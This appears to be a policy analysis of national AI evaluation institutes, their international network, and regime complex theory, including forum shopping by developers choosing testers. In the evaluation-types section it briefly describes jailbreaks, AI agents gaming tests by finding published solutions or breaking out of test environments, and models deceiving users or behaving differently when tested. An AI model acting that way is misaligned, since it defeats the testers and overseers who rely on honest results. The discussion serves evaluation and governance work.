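# National AI Evaluation Institutes: Many Separate Bodies or One Central One

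## National AI evaluation institutes and how they are linked

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or something close to it. Many were first called "AI safety institutes". They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, also belong to a loose association called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members compare methods and publish advice, but each still tests models under its own government's orders. It is an open question whether many separate institutes work better than one central body would.

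Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each has technical staff inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Evaluation is their main activity, but the institutes also do research, help write standards and act as a go-between for governments and industry.

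These institutes lack the powers of a drug regulator, which can refuse to license a medicine until the manufacturer hands over its trial data. They have to ask developers for information, and developers may refuse. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out that cooperation in their country is voluntary, so a company could release a model without letting public testers see it first, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when those testers judge a model's safety differently than it does.

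### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. Testers might give it expert questions in virology or a deliberately vulnerable computer network to break into. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran hacking tests on closed models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A related method, the uplift study, tests whether people who have the model do better at a dangerous task than people who don't.

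All such results depend on capability elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or adjusting a model so that a test shows what it can do. If testers do this badly, the model will score below its actual ability and seem safer than it is.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections that are meant to keep users from reaching those capabilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and testers look for jailbreaks (prompts or tricks that get past the refusals). Testing changes products most visibly here, because developers can often fix a weakness once someone has shown it to them. Safeguards offer much less protection for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

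In an agentic evaluation, the testers give the model tools, such as a browser and a command line, set it a goal and let it work through many steps by itself. This is harder to score because an agent may reach the right answer in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, such as by finding a published solution online. The testers therefore have to read the record of what the agent did as well as its final answer. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which recommends metrics that cover both the outcome and the path to it. The Singapore institute also recommends testing the whole system that people will use, including its tools and surrounding software, rather than the model alone. Agentic tests also carry the risk that an agent will break out of the test environment,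 which the British MPs list among the incidents that have damaged public trust.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm, such as whether it deceives the user, goes beyond its instructions to finish a task, or behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. These are probably the least settled of the tests, since a tendency may show up once in ten thousand runs, or only in situations that no tester thought to build. Unlike the other labels, which describe what testers want to know, "agentic" describes how they set the model up, so a single agentic test can be about capability, safeguards or propensity.

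Evaluations also differ in timing. In pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests the model before the developer releases it. A bad result at that stage can still lead to a fix or a delay. However, the testers need the developer's permission, they usually have to fit into a tight release schedule, and the developer may go on changing the model after they have finished. After release, testers can test the version the public gets, either by using a closed model as any customer would or by downloading an open-weight one. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, records an evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so findings about such a model can only warn people. American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing both before and after release, according to CDO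 Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### One evaluation, from request to report

A few weeks before a developer releases a new model, an institute might want to know how much the model would help someone attack a computer network.

The institute first asks for access, normally under a standing agreement with the company. The terms of access affect all the testing that follows. Testers using an ordinary interface see only what a customer would see. If the company also supplies a version without the usual refusals, they can measure the model's underlying capability separately from its safeguards. Without that version, it may be hard to tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

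The two sides then settle the scope. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators start by identifying the decision their work will inform and what result would change the next step. It suggests running light tests first to see whether deeper testing is worthwhile. In the network-attack case, that might mean a set of short hacking puzzles, followed by a long simulated break-in if the model does well.

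The testers then build the evaluation. They pick tasks, construct a sealed-off environment and set how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use per attempt and what counts as success, all of which affect the score. Much of this work runs on shared software. UK AISI publishes a free evaluation framework called Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it.

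Testers usually need more than one run. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten, and the testers read the logs and find that a tool kept returning an error. They repair the tool and rewrite the instructions, and the model now succeeds four times in ten. If nobody had read the logs, they would have reported a score of zero, which is why elicitation takes up so much of an evaluator's time. Once the set-up is stable, the team does the full run and grades it, using fixed rules where an answer is plainly right or wrong and human experts or another language model where it isn't.

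Institutes usually report their results to the developer first, including any weaknesses in the safeguards, so that its engineers can fix them. They also report to government officials. Deciding what to publish is harder. Canada's institute argues for disclosing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or the exact wording of a jailbreak. Publishing those details would help attackers and could also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

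After that the company decides whether to release the model. In Britain and the United States the institute has no veto.

### From one taskforce to a network

These institutes are modelled on Britain's. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. That month it also hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own institute. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU launched its AI Office early that year.

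At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes were the obvious bodies to do this work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are mostly the Seoul signatories, but Germany and Italy have no seats of their own, and Kenya, which did not sign, has one.

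The British and American institutes and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and by June the American one was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network took its present name in December, after a meeting in San Diego, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's change to evolving priorities and a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

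NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American role rather differently. CAISI would continue to advocate US interests in the Network, and it took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two governments plainly agree on measurement, but it is less clear that they want it for the same reasons.

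The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. At about the same time, they completed their first joint guidance on good practice. They plan to work next on common problems in evaluation, especially those involving agents.

Both of the leading institutes have had an unsettled year since then. UK AISI has kept its name, which its directors were still using on 30 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It is less clear which department it belongs to. The institute's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the new prime minister merged DSIT with the business department in July (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech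 Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government.

By mid-October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still common. The change followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the replacement as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

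The US centre has bigger problems than its name. A director appointed in April was gone within days. The next, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior people. Some critics fear that politics or deference to industry will influence its findings, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money. The centre has also had little legal protection. The House Science Committee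 advanced a bill in June to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but committee approval is an early step.

### The members, and who is missing

| Member | Body | Host | Powers over developers | Main remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Voluntary | Testing, monitoring of risks, advice to government |
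| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Voluntary | Safety research and evaluation |
| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission | Binding | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models, including by evaluation |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Voluntary | Coordinating the state's evaluation work |
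| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Founded under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Voluntary | Evaluation and guidance on standards |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute at the Network's founding | None | None | Taking part in the exchange of methods |
| Republic of Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | A state research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Voluntary | Evaluation and safety research |
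| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, by designation of the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Voluntary | Research, testing of whole AI systems |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | DSIT, which merged with the business department in July 2026 | Voluntary | Evaluation for national security and public safety, research on safeguards |
| United States | CAISSI, formerly CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary | Unclassified national-security evaluations, voluntary standards, assessment of foreign models |

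Members of the voluntary network differ widely in resources, remit and legal power. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget, although most of the leading Western developers have their headquarters in the United States. Its remit also extends beyond safety to national interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The EU's AI Office is the only member with legal power over developers of general-purpose models.

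China is the most important country missing from the international network, since, as the British MPs point out, firms there and in the United States build the majority of the most advanced models. China does have bodies with a roughly similar role to the institutes. In 2024 a group of Chinese organizations launched a Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether its listed projects were its own. Early in 2025 a number of leading Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the institutes. Like the Chinese network, it is a coalition of existing organizations rather than a single state laboratory. India, which set up a safety institute in 2025, is also not in the international network.

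Chinese models still get tested. Many are open-weight, and both UK AISI and CAISI have examined them. But the members have no regular way to see a Chinese model before its release, or to compare findings with whoever in China has tested it.

### Why the arrangement counts as fragmented

An architecture is fragmented if several independent bodies do the same kind of work under separate authorities, and centralized if a single body does the work or has authority over those that do. The Network is clearly fragmented, even though it has a coordinator, a common name and regular meetings.

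No member of the Network can give another member an order. The coordinator can propose a topic or arrange a meeting, but it can't assign a model to an institute or require a second test. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from UK AISI. The interruption lasted 17 days, and the Network had no authority to overrule the request.

Membership in the Network also doesn't require institutes to share results. Two institutes can agree to exchange findings or run a test together, as the British and American ones have done, and the Network encourages openness about methods. But a member can stop publishing without breaking any common rule, as CAISI did.

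The members also have no shared decision rule for which test result should lead to which action. If two institutes both found that the same model could carry out a serious cyberattack in three tries out of ten, one government might think that tolerable with good safeguards, while another might want the release delayed. Some members also lack risk thresholds of their own. Missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds come first on the British MPs' list of gaps in the UK's framework.

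However, fragmentation is a matter of degree, and Europe is a mixed case. The AI Office acts for the whole EU, so for the member states it is a central body, but France also has a national institute. Both belong to the Network.

At one end of the range, each institute would test alone and share nothing with the others. The present Network is a step or two away from that, with shared methods and separate authority. In closer arrangements, governments accept one another's results or bind themselves to common procedures. At the far end, a single world body has its own testers or has power over the national institutes. This last option has supporters. Linford (2026), in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, reported in September that twenty countries and the EU, but not the United States or China, had asked the United Nations for a watchdog able to verify compliance. The British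 MPs have called for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

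## What regime complex theory predicts when institutions overlap

Political scientists have studied overlapping institutions for more than twenty years, mostly in trade, health, security and the environment. They call a group of institutions that govern the same subject without a settled hierarchy a regime complex. They developed the theory for treaties and international organizations, so parts of it fit poorly with national bodies that test AI models. But it is still the fullest account of what happens when several authorities work on one problem.

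### Seeds, patents and the first regime complex

Raustiala and Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, to mean "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They were studying who controls the world's seeds and plant genes. For most of history nobody owned them, but by the 1990s governments treated wild plants as sovereign property and gave companies patents or similar rights over the varieties they bred. This change came about through five sets of arrangements: a convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an international network of crop research centres with seed banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

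Governments took their demands to the forums they thought most likely to accept them. Developing countries dominated the FAO, which in 1983 declared all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger intellectual property rights. Developing countries then used the biodiversity convention to call for a share of the profits from genetic resources, in language that partly undercut the trade agreement. Nearly the same governments belonged to both agreements, but they sent environment ministers to the biodiversity talks and trade ministers to the trade talks.

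These contradictions caused trouble for the seed banks, which had always been open to everyone. The 1992 biodiversity convention let countries restrict access to their plants. The banks first tried ignoring the new rules or keeping older samples apart from newer ones, but a modern crop may descend from dozens of strains, and working out who owned which part was nearly impossible. In 2002 governments agreed on a new treaty with a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Raustiala and Victor think negotiators typically adopt vague or conflicting rules, which people try to work with in practice before governments formally revise them.

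Later scholars have disagreed about which part of the definition matters most. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, emphasize the lack of hierarchy. Within a country, a court, a parliament or an election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules applies. International bodies often have no agreed way to do this, so a decision made in one can be undone in another. Hollway (2020), in *What makes a "regime complex" complex?*, argues that the deciding condition is whether the institutions depend on each other, and that having many institutions or links between them is not enough. On that view, two AI evaluation institutes that tested the same model without affecting each other would just be two separate institutes. In practice the institutes are less separate, as the 17-day interruption of UK AISI's access showed.

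### How overlap changes behaviour

Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* turned from the causes of overlap to its effects, the best known of which are three strategies. Forum shopping means choosing the body most likely to give a favourable decision in a particular case. Regime shifting means moving an issue to another body in order to change the wider rules. For example, after losing an argument over drug patents at the World Trade Organization, developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization to speak up for public health, then took its statements back to the trade negotiations. Strategic inconsistency means deliberately creating a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another, to have a choice of which to follow.

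Nobody knows how common these strategies are. Alter and Meunier warn that forum shopping isn't necessarily the most frequent effect just because scholars discuss it most.

*The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (Alter, Meunier and colleagues, 2007) collects case studies by several scholars. Judith Kelley's study of election monitors comes closest to AI testing. Monitors need an invitation from the government whose election they judge. Their verdict doesn't bind that government, but it affects how legitimate the government looks. Several groups often watch the same election, with none of them in charge. From 1975 to 2004, at least one of 18 major organizations was monitoring at 385 elections, and two or more were at about half of those.

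Some governments did shop for election monitors. Before Kenya's 1992 election, President Moi's government invited the Commonwealth Secretariat, which it expected to be friendly, and refused the US-based Carter Center. Governments also exploited disagreements among monitors after elections. When observers split over Zimbabwe's 2002 election, a government-controlled newspaper counted 24 teams in favour and nine against, and concluded that the minority should accept the majority's verdict.

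Yet monitors agreed with each other more often than not. Of the 577 missions in Kelley's data, which cover 1980 to 2004, 56 declined to condemn an election that another group had denounced. Of those, 22 endorsed the election and 34 stayed ambiguous. Where monitors agreed, governments found their criticism harder to dismiss. In Ukraine in 2004, most of the groups present said the presidential election had been rigged, which added to the pressure for a rerun. Kelley also doubts that a single UN monitor would have been better, because governments that distrusted it might have let in nobody at all. This is probably the best argument in the literature for having several testers when access is voluntary.

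Having several monitors also led to waste. They competed for publicity and funding, so they tended to gather in capital cities, where the journalists were, and neglected the countryside. AI institutes could make the same mistake if they all test the most famous models for the most talked-about dangers.

Overlap also has effects that don't depend on governments acting strategically. Alter and Meunier point out that when there are too many rules and meetings for anyone to follow, governments lean on experts and rules of thumb. The same few specialists keep meeting in different places, which builds trust and makes people more willing to experiment but can also lead to groupthink. AI evaluation looks like such a field, since several institutes already build their tests with the same British software. If that software or the way people use it had a flaw, several apparently independent results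 could share it.

Overlap can strengthen or weaken accountability. More institutions give more people a place to complain, but make it harder to tell who was responsible. Where governments agree about the problem and the solution, Alter and Meunier don't expect overlap to make much difference to accountability or anything else.

### Whether overlap favours the powerful

Daniel Drezner, who wrote the closing essay for Alter and colleagues, thinks overlap mostly helps powerful states. A single clear set of rules gives every country the same reference point, so a breach is easy to see and does some damage to the offender's reputation. Each additional institution weakens this effect by adding more standards, so a state that breaks one rule can often say it was following another. Keeping up with all the standards also takes lawyers and technical staff, which large governments have and small ones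 often lack.

His main example is again drug patents. In 2001 developing countries and aid groups won a declaration that made room for public health in the trade rules. The United States then made the declaration harder to implement and wrote stricter patent terms into trade deals with individual countries. Five years after the declaration, the charity Oxfam judged that little had changed. A victory in one forum was worth less because the stronger side could move to another.

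Alter and Raustiala cite research in which overlap also gave experts, campaigners and international civil servants more freedom to act. They ask how much difference overlap makes, since powerful states have long dominated world politics. The United Nations and the International Monetary Fund still give special roles to the United States and its European allies. Drezner's argument that overlap favours powerful states therefore supports centralization only if those states would find a central body harder to control. That isn't obvious in AI, because a world testing body would need the cooperation of the United States and China to get access to most of the leading models.

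### When competition turns into a division of labour

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude offer a more hopeful account. Alter and Raustiala quote their view that competition between institutions can cause turf battles but can also produce "a well-established division of labor". When the same governments belong to two organizations whose rules conflict, they may disagree about which rules are better, but they all have to live with the confusion, so they have a reason to let each organization keep part of the job. Over many separate decisions, a division of tasks emerges without anyone planning it. This is most likely when the supporters of the two organizations are about equally strong, because neither side can impose its choice.

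Institutions that share members can still duplicate each other's work. Stephanie Hofmann, in the collection by Alter and colleagues, studied NATO and the European Union's security and defence policy. The two organizations had many members in common, yet the EU largely copied NATO's structures, and both ran operations in support of the same African Union mission in Darfur. Britain wanted NATO to come first and France wanted a strong European alternative, while disputes involving Turkey and Cyprus blocked formal cooperation. The governments tolerated the duplication and paid for it.

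AI institutes have even less reason to sort out their overlaps, because each answers to its own government. Britain doesn't pay for CAISI and has no vote in it. France, which has its own institute and a share in the EU's, is a partial exception. Developers are the ones who regularly deal with several institutes at once. They may well push for a division of labour to avoid repeated tests, but the split that suits a company best could leave a difficult question with a weak tester.

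### Types of fragmentation

In 2009 Frank Biermann and colleagues sorted fragmented arrangements into three types by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their basic norms conflict, and whether the important countries support the same institutions. In synergistic fragmentation, nearly every country belongs to a core institution and the others are closely tied to it, as with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In cooperative fragmentation, the ties are looser and some important countries stay outside the core institution but still work with it. In conflictive fragmentation, rival groups of countries back institutions with incompatible norms, as in the clash between trade and biodiversity rules over plant genes.

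The Network looks mostly cooperative, since no member has declared another's approach illegitimate. China is harder to classify, because its bodies are outside the Network but haven't set up a clearly opposed system. If China and the United States began to promote incompatible test standards, the arrangement would become conflictive.

Political scientists also place regime complexes on two scales, hierarchy and differentiation. Hierarchy is the extent to which some institutions accept another's right to set the terms. Differentiation is the extent to which they do different jobs or cover different regions. The two can vary separately:

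- Global financial regulation is high on both. More than twenty specialized standard-setters work under the Financial Stability Board, and there is little forum shopping.
- Peacekeeping has a clear hierarchy but little specialization, because regional organizations do much the same work as the United Nations while relying on its resources and legal cover.
- Climate governance has many specialized bodies and no effective head.
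- Election monitoring is low on both, which leaves the most room for choosing a friendly judge.

A strong hierarchy reduces contradictions, but it is slow to adapt, and governments that are unhappy with it may have to build a rival. Specialization reduces forum shopping because there is no other institution to go to, but an institution with no competitor can drift from its purpose or do poor work without losing anything. AI institutes have almost no hierarchy and are only partly specialized, since several of them test the same models for the same dangers. They resemble the election monitors more than the financial regulators.

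### Where the theory fits badly

The Network isn't a regime complex by Alter and Raustiala's definition. Their definition excludes networks of national regulators, whose members share information and good practice but rarely claim authority as a group or compete for it. Such a network can still be part of a larger regime complex. Alter and Raustiala also allow for rare cases in which a national authority acts beyond its borders and conflicts with another. The EU's AI Office could become such a case, since the law it enforces also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe.

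Much of regime complex theory is about conflicting legal duties, but most of the institutes make no rules, and a test result isn't a duty. A company can't obey two contradictory laws, whereas two different scores for the same model may both be correct if the testers gave it different tools or more attempts. Scholars of regime complexes tend to see duplication as a drawback, but in measurement some duplication is a normal way to catch errors, since a second score may show that the first is wrong.

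Another difference is that most of the case studies involve governments choosing among international bodies they belong to, while in AI, private companies choose which government's testers to let in. These companies may care about trade secrets, release dates and their standing with regulators as much as about a lenient verdict. Cihon, Maas and Kemp have used similar ideas to compare central and fragmented AI governance as a whole. The ideas fit that broader subject more closely because it includes treaties and standards bodies.

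Finally, the evidence for the theory is weaker than its vocabulary suggests. Alter and Raustiala concede that scholars have been much better at mapping regime complexes than at explaining their effects, and they find that these effects don't all run in one direction. The parts that seem safest to apply to AI evaluation institutes are those that don't depend on legal rules: choice of judge, unequal power, competition for attention, and the influence of small groups of experts. Kelley found choice of judge and competition for attention among election monitors, who, like the institutes, make no binding decisions.

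### Six ways to judge the arrangement

In a 2011 paper on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor proposed six criteria for judging a regime complex. The criteria apply fairly easily to model testing.

| Criterion | General meaning | What it would mean for model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The institutions fit together and reinforce each other | People can compare results from different institutes, and developers don't get contradictory requests |
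| Accountability | Institutions answer to the people they affect | The public can find out who tested a model, what they found and who decided what to do about it |
| Determinacy | The rules are clear | Developers know which tests to expect and which results would cause alarm |
| Sustainability | The arrangement survives shocks | Testing goes on when one institute loses its director, its budget or its access |
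| Epistemic quality | The rules match the state of knowledge | Tests measure the ability or tendency in question, and testers fix them quickly when they don't |
| Fairness | Benefits reach widely and nobody faces arbitrary treatment | Countries without an institute get findings they can use, and testers treat domestic and foreign models alike |

These criteria can conflict. Fixed tests would give developers clarity, but they soon go out of date when models improve every few months, so greater determinacy can mean lower epistemic quality. Relying on a single laboratory would make results easier to compare, but would leave everyone without test results if that laboratory failed. A central body has an advantage on coherence and determinacy, while separate institutes should do better on sustainability, provided they don't all depend on the same government for access. Neither arrangement is clearly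 better on epistemic quality, which is arguably the most important criterion for a body whose main job is measurement.

Keohane and Victor's six criteria leave out speed. Climate negotiators can take years over a rule, but an AI institute may have only a few weeks before a model comes out. An arrangement could do well on all six criteria and still deliver its findings too late.

### Predictions for AI evaluation institutes

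With these adjustments, the theory leads to five predictions that evidence about the institutes could support or refute.

1. When developers can choose their tester, they will lean towards the institute they expect to be easiest on them, especially if a good report helps them with customers or regulators. If they give their deepest access to the most demanding testers instead, forum shopping is a smaller problem here than it was in election monitoring.

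2. Access will depend more on political power than on technical skill. The American institute should keep its access to American models even when its budget is small and its leadership unsettled, while foreign institutes should lose theirs when Washington objects. A smaller country that kept its access against American wishes, through expertise or by bargaining together with others, would be evidence against Drezner's view.

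3. Institutes that test the same model will usually reach compatible conclusions, and developers will find a shared finding harder to dismiss than a single report. Open contradictions should be uncommon and should cluster where methods are unsettled or governments have a stake in the answer. If repeated tests rarely catch an error or change a developer's mind, much of the case for duplication falls away.

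4. Institutes will be slow to divide up the work, because hardly any government has a stake in two of them, and they will crowd around the best-known models and risks. A lasting split by subject, in which institutes actually rely on each other's results, would count in favour of Gehring and Faude's more hopeful account.

5. Institutes will agree on how to run tests long before their governments agree on how much risk is acceptable. Alter and Meunier expect clear common rules where governments want similar things, and lasting ambiguity where they don't. Common risk thresholds for the main members would refute this prediction, and so would a split over basic testing methods.

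## Who decides which institute tests a model

The developer of a closed model usually decides which institute, if any, can test it before release. UK AISI needs an invitation, like the election monitors Kelley describes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer count on the companies' goodwill.

In *Forum shopping in global governance*, Murphy-Gregory and Kellow apply the term "forum shopping" to businesses and campaign groups as well as governments. A company would be forum shopping in their sense if it took its new model to the institute least likely to find fault with it.

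### Why a developer might shop for a tester

A clean report from a government laboratory can reassure a bank or hospital considering buying the model. The developer can also cite it when arguing against new regulation, or after an accident as evidence that it took reasonable care. A bad report might delay a release while a competitor goes ahead.

Shopping for a good report works only under four conditions:

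- Several institutes are able to test the model. Probably only a few of the existing ones have the staff for a long simulated break-in or a study of biological risks.
- The institutes differ in strictness, and the developer can tell which is which. It can learn this from published reports and from earlier tests of its own models.
- The developer is free to choose, because no law or government assigns the tester.
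- One report is enough. If customers or regulators insisted on a particular institute, a kind verdict from another would be of little use.

The fourth condition is the least settled for frontier models. British and American institutes have no veto, so no single document is mandatory for developers. This gives developers less reason to shop around for an institute, but it also lets them skip the test.

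### An example with three institutes

Suppose that a model has a serious flaw, such as a jailbreak that gets it to explain how to make a biological weapon, and that three institutes could test it. The strictest would catch the flaw with probability 0.9, the middle one with probability 0.7 and the laxest with probability 0.4. A developer who only wants a clean report goes to the laxest, so the chance of detection is 0.4. If somebody else draws the institute at random, the chance of detection is the average of the three:

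(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Out of 100 models with such a flaw, the laxest institute would miss 60, while a random draw would miss about 33. The institutes themselves are no better at testing in the second case. The whole gain comes from taking the choice away from the developer. (Using more than one tester would raise the figure further.)

Customers can partly protect themselves if they know how strict each institute is. If half of all new models have the flaw and the institutes never raise a false alarm, a clean report from a strict institute is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the flaw than one from a lenient institute.

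| Who tests the model | Chance of catching the flaw | Flawed models missed, out of 100 | Chance that a model with a clean report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest institute | 0.9 | 10 | 9% |
| Middle institute | 0.7 | 30 | 23% |
| Laxest institute | 0.4 | 60 | 38% |
| Institute drawn at random | 0.67 | 33 | 25% |

A careful customer would give less weight to a clean report from the laxest institute, so the developer would have less reason to go there. But few customers could tell how lax each real institute is, because nobody has published the institutes' detection rates, and even a famous institute might be lax on a particular kind of risk.

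Some developers would choose the strictest institute anyway, because they gain from learning about flaws early. Let B be what a clean report is worth to the company, F what it is worth to discover the flaw before release, and p the institute's chance of catching it. If the company gets either the clean report or the discovery, its expected gain is

(1 − p)B + pF = B + p(F − B)

The company prefers the laxest institute when B is larger than F, because its gain then shrinks as p rises, and the strictest when F is larger. With B at 10 and F at 4, the laxest institute is worth 7.6 to the company and the strictest 4.6. If F rises to 15 because an accident would be very expensive, the laxest is worth 12 and the strictest 14.5.

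The way institutes report their findings can make developers more willing to choose a strict tester. Institutes usually tell the developer first. If they then describe the repaired model, the company learns about the flaws and still gets most of the benefit of a clean report. However, outsiders may never learn how bad the first version was.

The detection rates might also change over time. An institute that developers avoid gets less practice and has less to show its own government. If the strictest institute in the example relaxed its tests to match the laxest, an institute picked at random would catch the flaw only half the time. So it matters from the start whether developers choose their tester, because assigning testers later would not restore the lost strictness.

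### What happened when factories hired their own inspectors

The best direct evidence on this mechanism comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many of its dirtier factories to submit an annual pollution audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, takes measurements and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. In carbon-offset markets, project developers also choose their own verifiers.

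*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories in Gujarat all said the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit one factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

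The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
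3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants had reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, with 73% of readings just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of the plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

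Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found 14%. The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied), presumably because they expected the regulator to get better information. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

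Some firms audited plants under both systems, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each auditor only with itself, they still found more truthful reporting when the factory had no power to hire the auditor, so the improvement didn't come from the new system attracting more honest people. This suggests that the professionalism of an institute's staff may not be enough to ensure truthful reports.

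The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They suspect the changes depend on one another. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements, and spot checks would be weaker if factories could still reward an auditor known for leniency. So the results don't prove that assigning testers would by itself improve AI evaluation.

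Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, AI institutes get their money from governments, so a developer can't pay them less for a bad report. But it can refuse them its next model, and an institute without models to test will struggle to keep its staff and reputation. The auditors also had the backing of a regulator that was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The British and American institutes have no comparable backing. No one can yet check a model test as neatly as the engineers checked a chimney, with the same instruments and an accepted procedure.

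### When shopping happens, and when it may help

The choice of forum can depend on precedent as well as a wish for leniency. Governments with a trade complaint can often take it to the World Trade Organization or a regional trade body, or drop it. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that they consider how a ruling would affect later disputes. A government wants to set a precedent where it will help with its own future complaints without helping others complain against it. Some governments would rather have no precedent at all. Busch illustrates this with disputes over Mexican brooms and Canadian periodicals.

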